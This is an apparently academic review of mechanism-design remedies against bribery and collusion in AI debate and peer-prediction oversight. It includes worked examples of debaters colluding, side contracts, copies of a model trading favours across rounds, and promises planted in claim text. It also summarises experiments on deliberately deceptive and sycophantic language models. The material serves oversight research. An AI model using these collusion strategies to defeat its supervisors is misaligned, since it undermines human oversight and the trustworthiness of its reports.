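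In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider a weak AI monitor that sets the rewards of a stronger AI. Both may have biases that the designer doesn't know, but the monitor can observe the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its chain of thought. In a simple model where losses grow with the square of the error, they construct a menu of reward schedules that leads the monitor, whatever its bias, to choose one under which the stronger system takes the action the human prefers. This suggests that a judge's stake in the verdict need not ruin its supervision. But the result doesn't automatically extend to bribery, because the bias in this model is a fixed preference, while a debater's bribe can depend on which schedule the judge chooses.

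### Correlated signals make honesty cheap

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 that a seller can learn what bidders would pay without leaving them any profit if their valuations are correlated. The seller offers each bidder a bet on what another bidder will report. The bet is fair if the bidder reports honestly, but a bidder who lies expects to lose. Peer prediction uses correlation in the same way to elicit signals.

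For two agents with two possible types each, Laffont and Martimort state the condition in terms of

ρ = *p*₁₁*p*₂₂ − *p*₁₂²,

where *p*₁₁ is the probability that both agents are of the first type, *p*₂₂ that both are of the second, and *p*₁₂ that the first agent is of the first type and the other of the second. The bets work if ρ isn't zero. In the claim-checking example, these probabilities are about 0.65, 0.15 and 0.10, and ρ is 0.09. The following bets make A's honesty worth exactly 1 more than a lie:

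| A's report | B says "sound" | B says "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| "sound" | A wins 0.27 | A loses 1.81 |
| "unsound" | A loses 1.27 | A wins 0.81 |

A receives the claim-checking payment minus a fee of 1.27 when B says "sound" and 1.81 when B says "unsound". With this fee, an honest A expects to break even after either signal. A can't influence the fee, so its incentives don't change.

The truth margin now costs the designer nothing on average. If the designer multiplies the bets by 100, an outsider must pay 100 to A for a false report, while the designer's expected cost stays at zero. So if the designer can impose fines, an outsider loses the advantage of paying only on the claims it cares about.

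The fines can be large, however. A would sometimes lose 181, and the method assumes that A cares only about its average payoff and can always pay. Laffont and Martimort show that the bets grow without limit as the correlation approaches zero. Few people would accept such terms, but a negative training reward costs a developer nothing. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents in general as free and unbounded. They show, as a benchmark, that if the agents also have distinct beliefs about one another, scoring each agent against the others' reports can implement any outcome. These results don't establish whether training would remain stable with rare penalties of 181.

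The defence works only if B, the agent whose report determines the bet, is honest. If the designer scores A against C and C against B, A can copy C's honest report and gain 0.41 per claim, the same as under the original payments. Multiplying the bets by 100 raises that gain to 41, so larger bets deter an outsider but make a deal with a respondent more profitable.

### What collusion does to these bets

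Laffont and Martimort study a government that decides how much of a public good to provide for two agents. Each agent values the good highly or only a little, and these valuations are positively correlated. If the agents act separately, the government can use bets to learn both valuations and provide the efficient amount at no extra cost. But the bets include a heavy tax when both agents report high valuations. Two agents with high valuations would avoid the tax by agreeing that one of them should report a low valuation.

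To prevent this, the government has to use smaller bets, leave some profit to agents with high valuations, and provide less than the efficient amount. The additional loss from collusion shrinks as the correlation weakens. Martimort and Laffont (1997) had already studied agents with uncorrelated information in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*. The later paper shows that collusion causes no additional loss in this case, provided the government's rule can treat the two agents differently.

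When the colluders' valuations are almost perfectly correlated, the government can benefit from their inability to verify each other's valuations. If they could verify them, the government's best rule would provide the same amount whether one agent or both reported a low valuation. If they can't, the government can cancel the project whenever the reports differ, which rarely happens when both agents are honest. The organiser has to stop an agent with a high valuation from posing as one with a low valuation, and this makes a joint lie too expensive to arrange. The government then does almost as well as it would without collusion.

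Distrust doesn't help when the correlation is weak, which Laffont and Martimort define as ρ ≤ (*p*₁₂ + *p*₂₂)*p*₁₂² / *p*₁₁. In the claim-checking example, this threshold is 0.0036 if "sound" takes the place of the high valuation and 0.047 if "unsound" does. Since ρ is 0.09, the signals count as strongly correlated either way. But they are far from perfectly correlated, so the most favourable result doesn't apply directly.

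A truth serum has a more basic problem, which is that respondents who care only about their payments have no reason to deceive each other. Suppose A and C sign a side contract to pool their claim-checking payments, divide them equally, and report "sound" only if both saw it. Each receives half of a total that is highest when the pair acts on its true signals, so neither gains by lying to the other. After seeing "sound", each expects 1.49 from the side contract and 1.34 from reporting separately. After seeing "unsound", each expects 2.11 from the contract and 1.60 from reporting separately. Both therefore accept the contract whatever they have seen.

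Distrust does hinder an outsider that wants the claim to fail. It explains why the expected cost given earlier rises from 0.75 per claim when C can see A's signal to 1.00 when C can see only A's report.

### Selling the decision to the agents

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, are much more optimistic. They begin with a buyer choosing between two suppliers, whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder does the job at the higher bidder's price, and the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one bids 1 and the buyer pays 1.

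The buyer can instead promise a fixed 2/3 to the supplier that loses the auction. The loser must then pay the winner the amount the winner bid. The cheaper supplier still gets the job, and the buyer pays 2/3 whatever the suppliers arrange. The suppliers bear the cost of any waste themselves, so they have no reason to collude.

Che and Kim extend this idea, which they call "selling the firm", to many kinds of contracts. The designer receives a fixed payoff equal to what it would have expected without collusion, and the agents keep everything else. The agents might still prefer a different decision from the one the designer intended, but to reach it, the organiser of the collusion would have to pay them to reveal their private information. Under the best rule for the designer, there isn't enough money left to do so.

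This works with two or more agents when their information is uncorrelated, but fails with two when it is correlated. With three or more agents, it almost always works even for correlated information, but if there are exactly three, at least one must have more than two possible types. The result therefore doesn't cover three agents whose checks can only come out "sound" or "unsound". If one agent's check could also be "inconclusive", the designer would have 36 payments to choose and 29 equations to satisfy, and a solution would exist for almost any set of probabilities.

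Che and Kim's condition is stricter than a truth serum needs, because it preserves the expected payment for every possible report, true or false. A designer who only wants honesty to be an equilibrium can fix the total payment even with three binary signals. Let *S*(A, C) be what A would earn under the claim-checking payments with C's report as the reference, and define *S*(C, B) and *S*(B, A) in the same way. The designer then pays

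- A: *S*(A, C) − *S*(C, B)
- C: *S*(C, B) − *S*(B, A)
- B: *S*(B, A) − *S*(A, C).

The payments always add up to zero, so the three agents together can't take any money from the designer. Each agent still loses 1 by lying when the others are honest, because it can't affect the amount that the designer subtracts from its reward. But as a group they lose nothing by saying "unsound" on every claim, so even a tiny outside stake would be enough to make them do it.

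If only A and C collude, this scheme does worse than the original payments. By always saying "unsound", the pair gains 1.97 per claim, up from 0.47, all of it from B. Che and Kim warn that a coalition may exploit honest agents as well as the designer. The designer can prevent this if the information is uncorrelated, the designer can identify two members of the coalition, and a suitable rule exists under which honest agents do best by telling the truth whatever the others know. Che and Kim leave open whether a designer can stop part of the group from colluding when the information is correlated, which is the situation here.

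They also assume that agents start colluding only after they have agreed to take part. Otherwise, two suppliers whose costs were both above 2/3 could refuse the buyer's offer. This assumption is easier to meet with AI debaters, since the developer decides whether they take part. The assumption about outside money is harder to meet. It allows the coalition to borrow from an outsider but requires the side payments to average zero, whereas an outsider that pays for false reports puts in more than it takes out.

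In *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) use a classifier to predict which bidders are colluding. Their auction sets the price from the bids of the presumed honest bidders, sells to those bidders first, and offers any remaining items to the presumed colluders at the same price. If the classifier is right, nobody can gain by misreporting, even though the colluders can share information and pay one another.

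In a debate, the equivalent would be to score A and C only against B. Kudva and colleagues find that falsely accusing an honest bidder does more harm than missing a colluder. In peer prediction with many respondents, missing a colluder may do more harm, because the colluder could become the reference for its partner, while an honest respondent removed by mistake would be easy to replace. But with only three agents, falsely accusing B would leave no honest reference. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't stop C from directly paying A an amount equal to A's truth margin.

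### How little a bribe-proof rule can respond

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, considers rules that choose an outcome and payments from the agents' reported valuations. A rule is bribe-proof if no agent can ever pay another to misreport in a way that leaves both better off. Schummer proves three increasingly strong results:

1. One agent's payoff can't jump when another agent's report changes slightly.
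2. One agent's payoff can't depend on other agents' reports at all. This requires that the possible valuations form a connected set, without gaps, and that either the number of outcomes is finite or the valuations are smoothly connected.
3. If the set of possible valuations is also rich enough, the rule must choose the same outcome and payments whatever the agents report.

*On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the last conclusion from weaker conditions. We can't learn anything from a bribe-proof rule of this kind.

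Small lies are hard to prevent under the Brier rule. An agent that shifts its forecast by *d* loses *d*² in expectation. Suppose C gains 0.1 × *d* from the shift. For any *d* below 0.1, C gains more than A loses, so C can profitably pay A to lie. The best shift for the pair is 0.05, where A loses 0.0025 and C gains 0.005. Multiplying the Brier payments by 100 reduces the best shift to 0.0005. If agents can misreport by any amount, C can always profit by paying for some distortion, though perhaps too little to matter.

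A debater that can report only "sound" or "unsound" can't tell a small lie. Its signals have a gap between them, so Schummer's connectedness condition fails, and a margin of 1 can deter every bribe below 1. The pessimistic result therefore applies less to the one-word reports in the claim-checking example than to schemes that ask for forecasts, such as BTS and robust BTS. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2015) studies bribe-proof rules for agents with only two possible values.

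### The assumptions that divide the results

The table compares the assumptions with the case of A and C colluding while B is honest.

| Result | Does it cover a colluding pair beside an honest agent? | What does it assume about the agents' information? |
|---|---|---|
| Tirole | Only if C is the judge | The judge can hide evidence but can't forge it |
| Crémer and McLean | No, each agent acts alone | Correlated, with a known prior |
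| Laffont and Martimort (2000) | No, both of two agents collude | Positively correlated, with a known prior |
| Che and Kim, full coalition | No | Either, but three binary signals are excluded if correlated |
| Che and Kim, partial coalition | Yes | Uncorrelated, with a known prior |
| Schummer | Yes, since one agent can bribe another | The rule must work for every combination of valuations |

Schummer's approach differs from Che and Kim's mainly in whether the rule can rely on beliefs. Schummer requires the rule to withstand bribery for every combination of valuations, even if the briber knows the other agent's valuation. Che and Kim's rule only has to work on average, given a prior that everyone knows. Che and Kim also assume that colluders don't know one another's private information, but this difference may matter less, since *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* finds that simple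 bribes can undermine efficient auctions in which honest bidding is always best, even when the bidders don't know one another's valuations. Che and Kim acknowledge that their rule requires a lot of shared knowledge and that weakening this requirement would probably make collusion costly to prevent.

Che and Kim start from a different assumption than Jurca and Faltings, who found that no payment rule can protect the truth if all the respondents collude and can pay one another. Che and Kim assume that the designer cares about the decision and the money, and that a decision's value to the designer doesn't depend on the agents' private information. For example, a buyer who receives the same goods at the same price loses nothing if the suppliers lied about their costs. In a debate, by contrast, the value of a verdict depends on whether the claim is sound. To sell the decision to the debaters,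 the designer would have to charge them for wrong verdicts, which it can't do without knowing the right answer.

An outside stake makes this difference worse. In these models, C's stake would be a private valuation, counted like any other benefit in determining the efficient decision. If C gained 10 from a false verdict and nobody else in the coalition had much to lose, selling the decision to the agents would let C buy the verdict.

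## Changing the scheme so that buying a report costs more

### Larger rewards

A designer whose only tool is money can multiply the rewards until A's truth margin exceeds C's stake. If a false "unsound" report is worth 10 to C, the claim-checking payments must be ten times as large. An honest debater then earns about 14 on every claim, including those C doesn't care about.

Deterring a coalition of two takes much larger rewards than deterring one agent. Suppose the designer scores reports against B's honest report with the Brier rule, adding up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the margins given earlier. An agent on its own in effect submits a forecast of 0.87 or 0.39, and a lie lowers its expected score by 2 × 0.48², or 0.46. A and C together submit 0.89, 0.70 or 0.19, depending on how many of them say "sound". The lie that loses the pair the least is to report one "sound"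 after seeing two, which lowers their expected score by 2 × 0.19², or 0.07. C needs no bigger lie if a single "unsound" is enough to fail the claim. To withstand a stake of 10, the designer must multiply the score by 22 for a lone reporter and by 137 for the pair, about six times as much.

The stake itself may shrink if it depends on the outcome. Goel, van Schreven and colleagues (2019), in *Infochain*, consider customers who report whether a web service was fast enough. Each customer who reports bad service gets a refund, which is larger if more of the others also report bad service. The designer pays for matching reports, with a higher payment for rarer answers, and multiplies these payments by a constant α. Honesty is a strict equilibrium if

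α > *c*(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) / (*n*β).

Here *c* is the full refund and *n* is the number of customers. A customer who got good service assigns probability at most γ to another customer having had bad service, and β measures how strongly the customers' experiences are related. The required α falls as *n* rises because each report has less effect on the refund.

In their example, the service is good 95% of the time, and the payments come to only 1.2% of the refund per customer with ten customers and 0.7% with 25. But the assumed probabilities are inconsistent. Good service is supposed to raise a customer's estimate that another customer also got good service from 95% to 96%, and bad service to raise the estimate that another also got bad service from 5% to 6%. If all customers face the same odds, a rise to 96% in the first estimate implies a rise to 24% in the second, not 6%. With that correction,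 the payments are about 13% and 7% of the refund, which is still cheap. This suggests that adding respondents would help if A were tempted by a shared training reward that depends on the verdict. It wouldn't help if C paid A for the report itself.

Larger rewards also do not stop C from using the promise that it never has to pay. If the designer multiplies the claim-checking payments by ten, C promises each debater 15.4 instead of 1.54 and still pays nothing.

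### More respondents and a random reference

When C is a respondent, the designer can make A's reference report less likely to come from C. Suppose the designer draws each agent's reference at random from all the other respondents, and A and C always say "unsound". A and C each earn 2.62 when matched with the other and an average of 0.66 when not. Honesty earns 1.41, so they gain from this plan only if they are matched more than 38% of the time. With three respondents, the chance of a match is one half and each gains 0.23 compared with honesty, while with four the chance is one third and each loses 0.09.

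The fourth respondent therefore makes the plan slightly unprofitable. If C has a stake in the claim's failure, a gain of 0.19 per claim is enough to cover the loss for both. The gain needed rises to 0.52 with five respondents and 1.06 with ten, and never exceeds 1.50. The plan is also easy to keep to, because even with four respondents, an agent that expects its partner to say "unsound" earns more by saying it too, whatever it has seen.

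With only three respondents, the random draw is worse in one respect than scoring the agents in a circle, because both colluders gain without a side payment.

Adding respondents shrinks the gain from copying but never eliminates it. If C reports honestly and A repeats C's report, each gains 0.41 when the draw pairs them and loses nothing otherwise. The average gain is 0.14 each with four respondents and 0.04 with eleven, though a small cost of communicating would outweigh this gain.

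The agents mustn't be able to predict the draw. This is hard to ensure in Goel and colleagues' setting because everything on a blockchain is public, including the seed of a random number generator. They use a block's time stamp and mining difficulty as the seed, which is safe as long as the miners have more to lose by cheating than they could gain from the reports. A developer who trains debaters can make the draw in private after the reports are in.

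### Checks against a trusted answer

A designer can sometimes get a trusted answer, for example by paying an expert to work through the claim. Doing this every time would make the debaters' reports unnecessary, so the remedy is useful only if a few checks are enough.

Suppose the trusted answer settles whether the claim is sound. If the designer pays 1.125 for a correct "sound" and 2 for a correct "unsound", A expects to earn exactly 1 more by reporting truthfully, whichever signal it receives. The designer checks a random share *p* of claims, multiplies the payments on those claims by *k*, and pays a flat amount on the rest. A false report then lowers A's expected payment by *p* × *k*, so to deter a third agent with a stake of *V*, the designer must check at least *V* / *k* of the claims. If the stake is 10 and the designer can pay no more than 100 for a report, *k* can be at most 50, and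 the designer must check at least one claim in five.

Since A's reward no longer depends on other agents' reports, C can't reward A through its own report. The free promise to both debaters fails too, because C would have to compensate each of them for every false report.

The designer must also check claims often enough to motivate the debaters to do the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the lowest sufficient rate is the cost of the effort divided by how much the effort adds to an agent's expected payment on a checked claim. In the claim-checking example, an honest debater earns an average of 1.15 on a checked claim, and one that always says "sound" without looking earns 0.90. If the effort of looking costs a debater 0.1, the designer must check 40% of claims, or 4% if it multiplies the payments by ten.

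Teachers already use this method when students grade one another's work. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes software that assigns teaching assistants to regrade randomly chosen assignments and then mark the students' reviews of them on a ten-point scale. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years. Those students probably had less to gain from a false grade than C has from a false verdict.

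### Whether checks make peer prediction superfluous

Gao and colleagues go further and argue that a designer who has trusted checks should drop peer prediction, because agents can coordinate on something easy to see, such as the length of an essay, instead of doing the work. They prove that a scheme can't guarantee that honesty pays best if it compares only the agents' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how the signals are distributed.

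Checks added to a peer prediction scheme have to outweigh everything the group earns by coordinating, whereas with flat pay on unchecked claims, checks only have to make honesty better for one agent at a time. Gao and colleagues prove that making honesty the best-paid equilibrium therefore takes at least as many checks with peer prediction as without it. The proof covers every published peer prediction scheme they knew of, including robust BTS if it uses a symmetric scoring rule.

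The theorem doesn't cover the claim-checking payments, because they require the prior, but they have the same problem. On unchecked claims, A and B each earn 1.22 more by always saying "unsound" than by being honest. On checked claims, with payments of 1.125 and 2, always saying "unsound" earns them 0.75 less than honesty. Honesty therefore pays better overall only if the designer checks more than 62% of claims. If pay on unchecked claims were flat and effort had no cost, checking any positive fraction of claims would be enough.

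One reply is that the designer may be unable to raise the payments. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the designer nothing, as with grades or virtual points, and leave limiting both checks and rewards to future work. If the payments are fixed and the designer checks 10% of claims, a false report costs A only 0.10 under flat pay, but 1 if the designer uses the claim-checking payments on the other 90% and B is honest. Peer prediction therefore makes the bribe ten times as expensive for the same number of checks. It helps against an outsider who can reach only A, but does harm if A and B are likely to collude.

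The designer can also choose which reports to check. Gao and colleagues used a fixed rate and suggested that varying it might work better. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) makes the probability of a check depend on what the graders report. In the claim-checking example, a designer who can impose fines needs to check only reports of "unsound". The designer pays 2 if the check confirms the report, fines A 1.125 if it doesn't, and pays nothing for "sound". The truth margin is still 1 after either signal. Because an honest debater says "unsound" on only a quarter of claims, the share of claims checked falls from one in five to one in twenty.

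Goel and colleagues suggest checking only when the share of customers reporting bad service passes a threshold, and imposing a penalty much larger than the refund if the check finds nothing wrong. This is meant to keep customers from all reporting bad service, and a believable threat costs little because the designer rarely has to carry it out. A coalition small enough to stay below the threshold would avoid the check.

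Peer prediction can also spread the effect of a few checks. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in a tree. The designer checks the top layer against trusted grades and scores each lower layer by peer prediction. If the checks make the top layer honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down the tree. The students have to know which layer they are in. The scheme prevents the students from all settling on a dishonest answer, but C can still buy one report from an agent in a lower layer by paying that agent's truth margin.

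A more serious limit in debate is that trusted answers may be available only for easy claims, because an expert may be unable to settle the hard ones. If A can tell which claims an expert can settle, it can be honest about those and accept bribes on the rest. Gao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each agent treats all objects alike. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes schemes that are meant to penalize members of a lying coalition more than they could gain, but these schemes deal with facts that eventually become common knowledge, such as election results.

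### Rewards for reporting an offer

The designer could instead pay A a reward *W* for proving that C offered it a bribe. If A does so and then answers honestly, it earns its usual reward plus *W*, so C must offer A more than *W* plus the truth margin. With a margin of 1, a reward of 9 is enough to deter C when its stake is 10. If C is deterred and makes no offer, the designer never pays *W*, whereas raising the truth margin to 10 would cost about 14 per debater on every claim.

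A should be able to claim the reward even after accepting C's money. A could then keep the bribe and report the deal, and the designer would discard the false report. To prevent this, C would have to withhold payment until A could no longer claim the reward, so A would have to trust C to pay.

But a reward of 9 is more than six times what an honest debater earns on a claim, so A has good reason to invent offers. Suppose the designer accepts one invented offer in ten. A penalty of just over 1 for each reported offer the designer rejects makes inventing them unprofitable, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.9 × 1.01. The penalty also makes honest reporting riskier. If A can prove a real offer only 60% of the time, its expected gain from reporting one is 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5, and the price C must pay is 6 instead of 10.

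Better evidence doesn't prevent staged offers, because C can make a real offer just so that A can report it, and the two can split the 9. To prevent this, the designer has to fine C at least 9. That may be possible if C is a respondent or an AI judge whose reward the designer controls, but probably not if C is an outsider. Without the fine, the reward gives an outsider a reason to make the offers it was meant to discourage.

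The designer could also reward B for exposing a debate that A threw. If the judge then holds a new debate, B loses 2*ps* on average by giving up a certain win, where *p* is the honest side's chance of winning and *s* is the stake. With *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the reward must exceed 1.8. As before, the designer needs a way to tell a thrown debate from one that A argued badly.

None of this helps when A's training reward includes part of C's, because C never makes an offer.

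### Limits on payments and contact

If C can't transfer anything that A values, C loses its only influence over A. Jurca and Faltings point out that even monetary rewards may be hard to pass on, because small payments are difficult and expensive to make. A developer can go further by giving the agents no budget or tradable resources.

Even if the designer bans transfers, a respondent can still influence the outcome through its own report. When the designer scores the agents in a circle, the ban deters a C that cares only about its reward, but not one with a stake of more than 0.75 in the claim's failure. A judge whose verdict sets A's reward can also reward A without a transfer.

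Favours in later rounds can also replace payments. Suppose A and C swap places in the circle after each claim, so that whichever agent loses an average of 0.75 on one claim gains 1.22 on the next. When C has seen "sound", it can earn 1 more now by being honest, but A will then stop cooperating. If later rewards count as much as present ones, C keeps to the deal when the chance of another claim together is at least 72% each time. At 72%, they would share about two and a half further claims on average, so a ban on transfers does little to stop agents that work together regularly.

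To prevent such exchanges, the designer can clear the agents' memory between claims and change their partners. If the designer draws three agents from a pool of fifty for each claim, C has only a 4% chance of being grouped with A the next time it is picked. This doesn't help if every agent in the pool has a habit of returning favours, as copies of one model easily could, because any partner can then return the favour to C. Training that credits each report only with its own reward should weaken the habit, since the agent doing the favour always loses reward.

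Limiting contact between the agents can prevent copying, because A must learn C's report before submitting its own. The designer can isolate the agents until both have reported. Han and colleagues suggest assigning tasks at random and allowing very little time to answer, such as 30 seconds. Goel and colleagues use a blockchain, where each agent first submits a scrambled version of its answer and reveals the key only when all the answers are in. But anyone can then read the answers, including an outsider checking whether A has earned its bribe. Keeping A's report secret, so that C can see only the verdict, helps a little by raising C's expected cost from 1.00 to 1.15 per claim.

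Isolating the agents doesn't undo agreements they reached earlier, and a plan to always say "unsound" requires no contact after the check. Jurca and Faltings note that a public blog could tell everyone which answer to give, without the colluders contacting one another. An outsider can also make a promise publicly, and if C wrote the claim under review, it could put the promise in the text. Since the designer can't keep A from reading the claim, it can't block such a promise, but it can prevent C from paying.

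### Which remedy helps against which third agent

| Remedy | C is an outsider | C is a respondent | C is the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rewards | Yes, up to the truth margin, if C can reach only A | Yes, if B is the reference, but the score must be about six times larger | Only if the verdict doesn't set A's reward |
| More respondents and a random reference | No, if C pays for the report itself | Yes, from four respondents, but weakly and not against copying | No |
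| Checks against a trusted answer | Yes, if A can't tell which claims the designer will check | Yes, on the same condition | Only if someone else makes the checks |
| Rewards for reporting an offer | Only if the designer can fine C for staged offers | Yes, if A can prove the offer and the designer can fine C | Yes, on the same conditions, if someone else hears the complaint |
| Limits on transfers | Yes, unless A's training reward includes part of C's | Only if C has little stake in the verdict and won't meet A again | Only if the verdict doesn't set A's reward |
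| Limits on contact before reporting | Little, since a public promise is enough | Yes against copying, but not against earlier agreements | Little, since A must present its case to the judge |

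## What existing experiments have measured

The remedies above assume that agents respond to rewards roughly as the theory predicts. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, first with people and more recently with language models.

### People paid by peer prediction

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. They recruited more than 3,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a Halloween-themed game. In each round, a group of three or four players visited one of two types of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so it paid each player by comparing their claim with the others', using Jurca and Faltings' rules. Players stayed in the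 same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but they could see a summary of the group's earlier claims.

In one example payment rule from the paper, players earn an average of $0.91 if everyone is honest, but $1.50 or $1.20 if everyone always names the same candy. Under rules of this kind, most players settled on naming the same candy whatever they had received. The researchers then tried rules for four players that made unanimous claims unstable or less profitable than honesty. These rules stopped players from agreeing on one candy, but didn't make them honest. A comparison group of 411 people played alone for a flat payment, and most of them were consistently honest.

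Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that reporting a candy takes almost no effort and that nobody told the players honesty was an equilibrium. The low effort limits the comparison with flat pay, because flat pay would give people no reason to do a harder task properly. Flat pay also relied on the players' existing preference for honesty. A debater might have a similar preference from earlier training, but a reward that ignores its answers does nothing to preserve it.

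No player cared which candy the others named, and players couldn't pay each other, but most groups still found a profitable way to tell the clown nothing. A third agent that promised to compensate anyone left in the minority would have pushed the groups towards an outcome that most of them reached without help.

Rewarding people for matching others' reports seems to work better when those reports come from someone trustworthy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a trial by Karger and colleagues (2021) that gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some participants earned more for predicting the real outcome, some for matching the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", and some just gave their opinion. The first two groups did about equally well, and both were more accurate than the third. The superforecasters were paid for accuracy,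 so participants could reasonably treat their forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, whereas the reference in the candy game was another player with the same incentive to coordinate.

Evidence on BTS is harder to interpret. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey by John and colleagues (2012) in which psychologists with BTS incentives admitted to questionable research practices more often than a control group did. People rarely confess to something embarrassing they haven't done, so these respondents were probably more honest, but nobody could check their answers. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested BTS payments in several studies, mainly by asking people what they recognised.

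Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and finds the evidence that they improve self-reports "sparse and generally weak". He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks the main obstacle is that most of the formulas are too complex to explain easily to the people being paid. This should matter less for AI agents, since training can push a model towards whatever earns more without any explanation. But training could also lead the model to a dishonest equilibrium.

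Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, found that peer prediction on a live polling platform could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event.

Lehmann's review assumes that respondents care only about their pay. He notes that respondents who also care about the final decision, as a debater with a share in C's reward would, need different schemes. *Paying for the Truth*, a field experiment in India, studied such respondents. Farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would determine who won cash prizes, and the researchers varied whether the farmers received incentives for accuracy.

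### Language models as respondents

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's source-target-expert scheme to language models. They rewarded each answer for helping an expert model predict another model's answer. They collected 37,079 questions across 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to check the results.

In their training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, told one copy to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. Finally, they trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. It regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training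 on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

Small experts were also better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source to predict the other models' answers, so a misleading answer from the source harms its prediction more. An expert as capable as the other models gains little from the source because it can predict their answers without it.

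These results are mostly averages over many questions. In a question-by-question comparison of an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. A designer looking for a habitual liar can average out this noise. The noise matters more if C wants to change only one answer, because a lie on any particular claim has a fair chance of outscoring the truth.

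The scheme also worked better in some subjects than others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics categories, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) compared several versions of BTS with a plain majority vote as ways to choose among answers. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of BTS was about one percentage point less accurate than the vote. A test on 150 general-knowledge and reasoning questions showed the same pattern.

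The difference is statistically significant but probably depends on only a few items. Liu's p-values are 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039, which an exact test would give if six, eight or nine items, respectively, all favoured the majority vote.

BTS did reduce calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the chance of being right, by 21% to 32%. Liu recommends using it to estimate confidence rather than to replace voting.

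### How shared training data affects the signals

The claim-checking example assumes that the agents err independently. Liu argues that language models do not, because they have learned from much of the same data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose four models have all learned the same wrong fact about a programming library. They all approve a faulty piece of code and predict that the others will approve it too. The answer is exactly as common as they predicted, so its information score is zero and BTS doesn't reveal the error. BTS can correct a majority only if some models have information the others lack.

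Under peer prediction, however, shared mistakes can strengthen A's incentive to tell the truth. Suppose that A's and B's checks are independent on half of all claims, but on the other half both rely on the same remembered fact and always get the same result. A then expects B to agree 93.5% of the time instead of 87% after seeing "sound", and 80.5% instead of 61% after seeing "unsound". Under the claim-checking payments, A's truth margin rises from 1 to 1.27 after "sound" and 1.81 after "unsound", so C has to pay more for a false report.

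But shared training makes the honest reports less useful. When both debaters report "sound", the probability that the claim is unsound rises from 0.7% to 2.5%. Shared training can therefore increase the reward for honesty and the price of a bribe while making the debaters more likely to be wrong together. An experiment that measured only how often the debaters reported their own signals would not detect the increase in shared errors.

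### Fixed answers and models that adapt

Liu scored answers the models had already given. None of the models received a reward, so the experiment tested BTS as a way of combining answers, not as an incentive.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answers in a fixed collection, all of which were scored before training began. The model couldn't try a new kind of answer and find out whether the expert would reward it, which is what a debater would do to get C's money without losing much of its own reward. A score that separates honest answers from ordinary lies may fail against lies that a model has developed specifically to score well.

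Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a model on true/false questions in which the user had already stated a view. BTS scored each response against the model's other responses to the same question, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on the correct answers did about as well, and a third did worse.

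The improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the forecast score. Robust BTS, the version designed for as few as three respondents, didn't reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, which asks for no forecasts but gives larger rewards for rarer answers, did. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rare answers causes the reduction, but they call this a conjecture because they tested only four schemes on one dataset. If they are right, a designer with three respondents can't assume that robust BTS will affect training the same way BTS does.

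The user in this experiment resembles a third agent who wants a particular answer, but the user doesn't pay for it. The researchers attribute much of the model's tendency to agree with users to earlier training that rewarded agreement. BTS training removed that tendency after the reward had ended. The experiment doesn't test what would happen if a third agent kept paying for the false answer during training.

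Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that a whole group can't earn a higher information score by agreeing in advance on a symmetric answering rule than by being honest. The proof doesn't cover a bribe to one respondent, because that respondent would follow a different rule from the others.

### Whether debate helps the judge

If the judge's verdict sets the debaters' rewards, the judge has to be competent as well as honest for those rewards to track the truth. In the experiments up to 2024, debate helped judges most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters didn't have that advantage, judges who read a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered on their own.

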